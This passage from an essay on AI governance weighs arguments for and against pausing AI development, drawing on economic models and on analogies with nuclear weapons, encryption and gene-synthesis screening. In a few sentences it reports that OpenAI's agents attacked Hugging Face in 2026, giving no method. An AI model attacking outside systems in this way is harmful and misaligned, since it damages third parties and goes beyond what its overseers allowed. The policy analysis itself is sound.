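Early restriction has drawbacks even when it takes nothing away from existing users. People may wait longer for better medicines or cheaper services, and researchers learn less about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models now looks premature, because later models caused no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens their claim about harm but supports their point about learning, because it gave companies evidence about large groups of agents that theory alone could not have provided.

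Rivals may also keep developing AI when one country stops. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, stopping alone would not give the United States the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei hoped for. The gap between countries changes as models improve, so the estimates are rough at best.

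Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that even many governments acting together could hold back a technology as valuable as AI might become. In their model, the economy consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If AI could do 90 per cent of those tasks at almost no cost, and workers and machines moved to the other 10 per cent, total output could rise a hundredfold. That number depends on strong assumptions, including practically unlimited AI labour. But a country that refused even a small part of such a gain would fall far behind its neighbours, economically and perhaps militarily.

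Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power. Countries had strong military reasons to acquire the bomb, and arms control slowed its spread but did not stop it. They also cite England's attempts to keep its industrial technology to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got machines and plans out of the country, and the government eventually repealed the laws.

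Limits on AI training would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, because governments would have to watch more people. Erdil and Besiroglu see no reason why training should always need a huge data centre, since the human brain shows that intelligence does not require one. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year.

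Their conclusion is only about whether regulation could hold back AI's economic effects for decades, and they accept that it could delay them. They also expected very large training runs to remain easy enough to regulate for some time, and thought a frightening failure might lead governments to act. A delay of a few years, though too short for someone who wants to stop advanced AI permanently, could be valuable to people who need time to make it safe. The English example is also weaker evidence about an international agreement, because other countries wanted the machines and had never agreed to the ban.

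Erdil and Besiroglu's argument also depends on AI that can replace most human labour, which would bring far larger gains than firms expected in 2026. If AI becomes as valuable as they think possible, the pressure against restricting it should grow enormously, which is a reason to negotiate while the gains still look modest.

### How far historical comparisons apply to AI

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a complete guide and that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs rare, expensive equipment, governments can use some of the methods they apply to nuclear material. If AI poses little danger, private bodies could set most of the standards, as they do for the internet. If it becomes dangerous and cheap, he recommends looking to genetic engineering, where scientists and public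 institutions developed rules together, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

AI could move from one of these situations to another. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips, but better algorithms may eventually let a small group train an equally dangerous model. Inspections designed for large data centres would then stop working.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons and is harder to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they can reveal why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

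In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The *Global Times* made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal eighty years later. An agreement that freezes AI development while one country is ahead will probably need to offer the others something in return.

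Vermeer also argues that a moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless the people involved agree on the risk, and notes that even many signatories of the 2023 letter ignored its call for a pause. He thought an incident that made the public sharply aware of the danger might change this. The attack on Hugging Face partly tested that idea. It led companies to pause some work but did not persuade the US government to slow AI down.

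### Gene synthesis

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and crops, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail.

Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, whose members voluntarily check both the sequence ordered and the customer. In 2024 the American government issued rules intended to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Trump administration ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025.

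Restricting the dangerous use first is easier for synthetic DNA than for AI. Only a small share of orders contain worrying sequences, so a supplier can refuse or investigate those and fill the rest. Laboratories may therefore depend heavily on synthetic DNA and still lose very little through screening. Screening has gaps, because a customer can split an order between suppliers, and a list of known dangers will miss an unfamiliar one. It also adds costs that competitors can avoid by not screening. Applying the same rule to every supplier would remove that disadvantage, much as DuPont preferred a treaty on CFCs to another US-only limit.

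The case for acting before equipment spreads also applies to gene synthesis. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make DNA on site. If thousands of laboratories bought machines without built-in screening, checks at the main suppliers would catch fewer dangerous orders, and governments would have to replace or modify the machines. Requiring screening in new machines while few laboratories own one would be much cheaper. A phase-out schedule matters less, since hardly anyone wants to end gene synthesis, and compensation would be a minor issue because screening leaves most of the business intact.

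Earlier limits on genetic research suggest how much agreement matters. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere complied. The next year, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could resume under specific restrictions. The field was small, the risk was mainly technical, and the halt was meant to be temporary.

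Agreement was harder to reach on editing human embryos than it had been at Asilomar. Many scientists had called for a halt, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese regulations and later went to prison, but other researchers had known of his work and not stopped it. Leading scientists then disagreed about whether a new moratorium would help. By then more people had a stake in the research and commercial interests were larger, which fits the idea that restraint becomes harder as a technology develops. But the debate had also become a moral one about changing future generations, and Vermeer thinks this made agreement harder.
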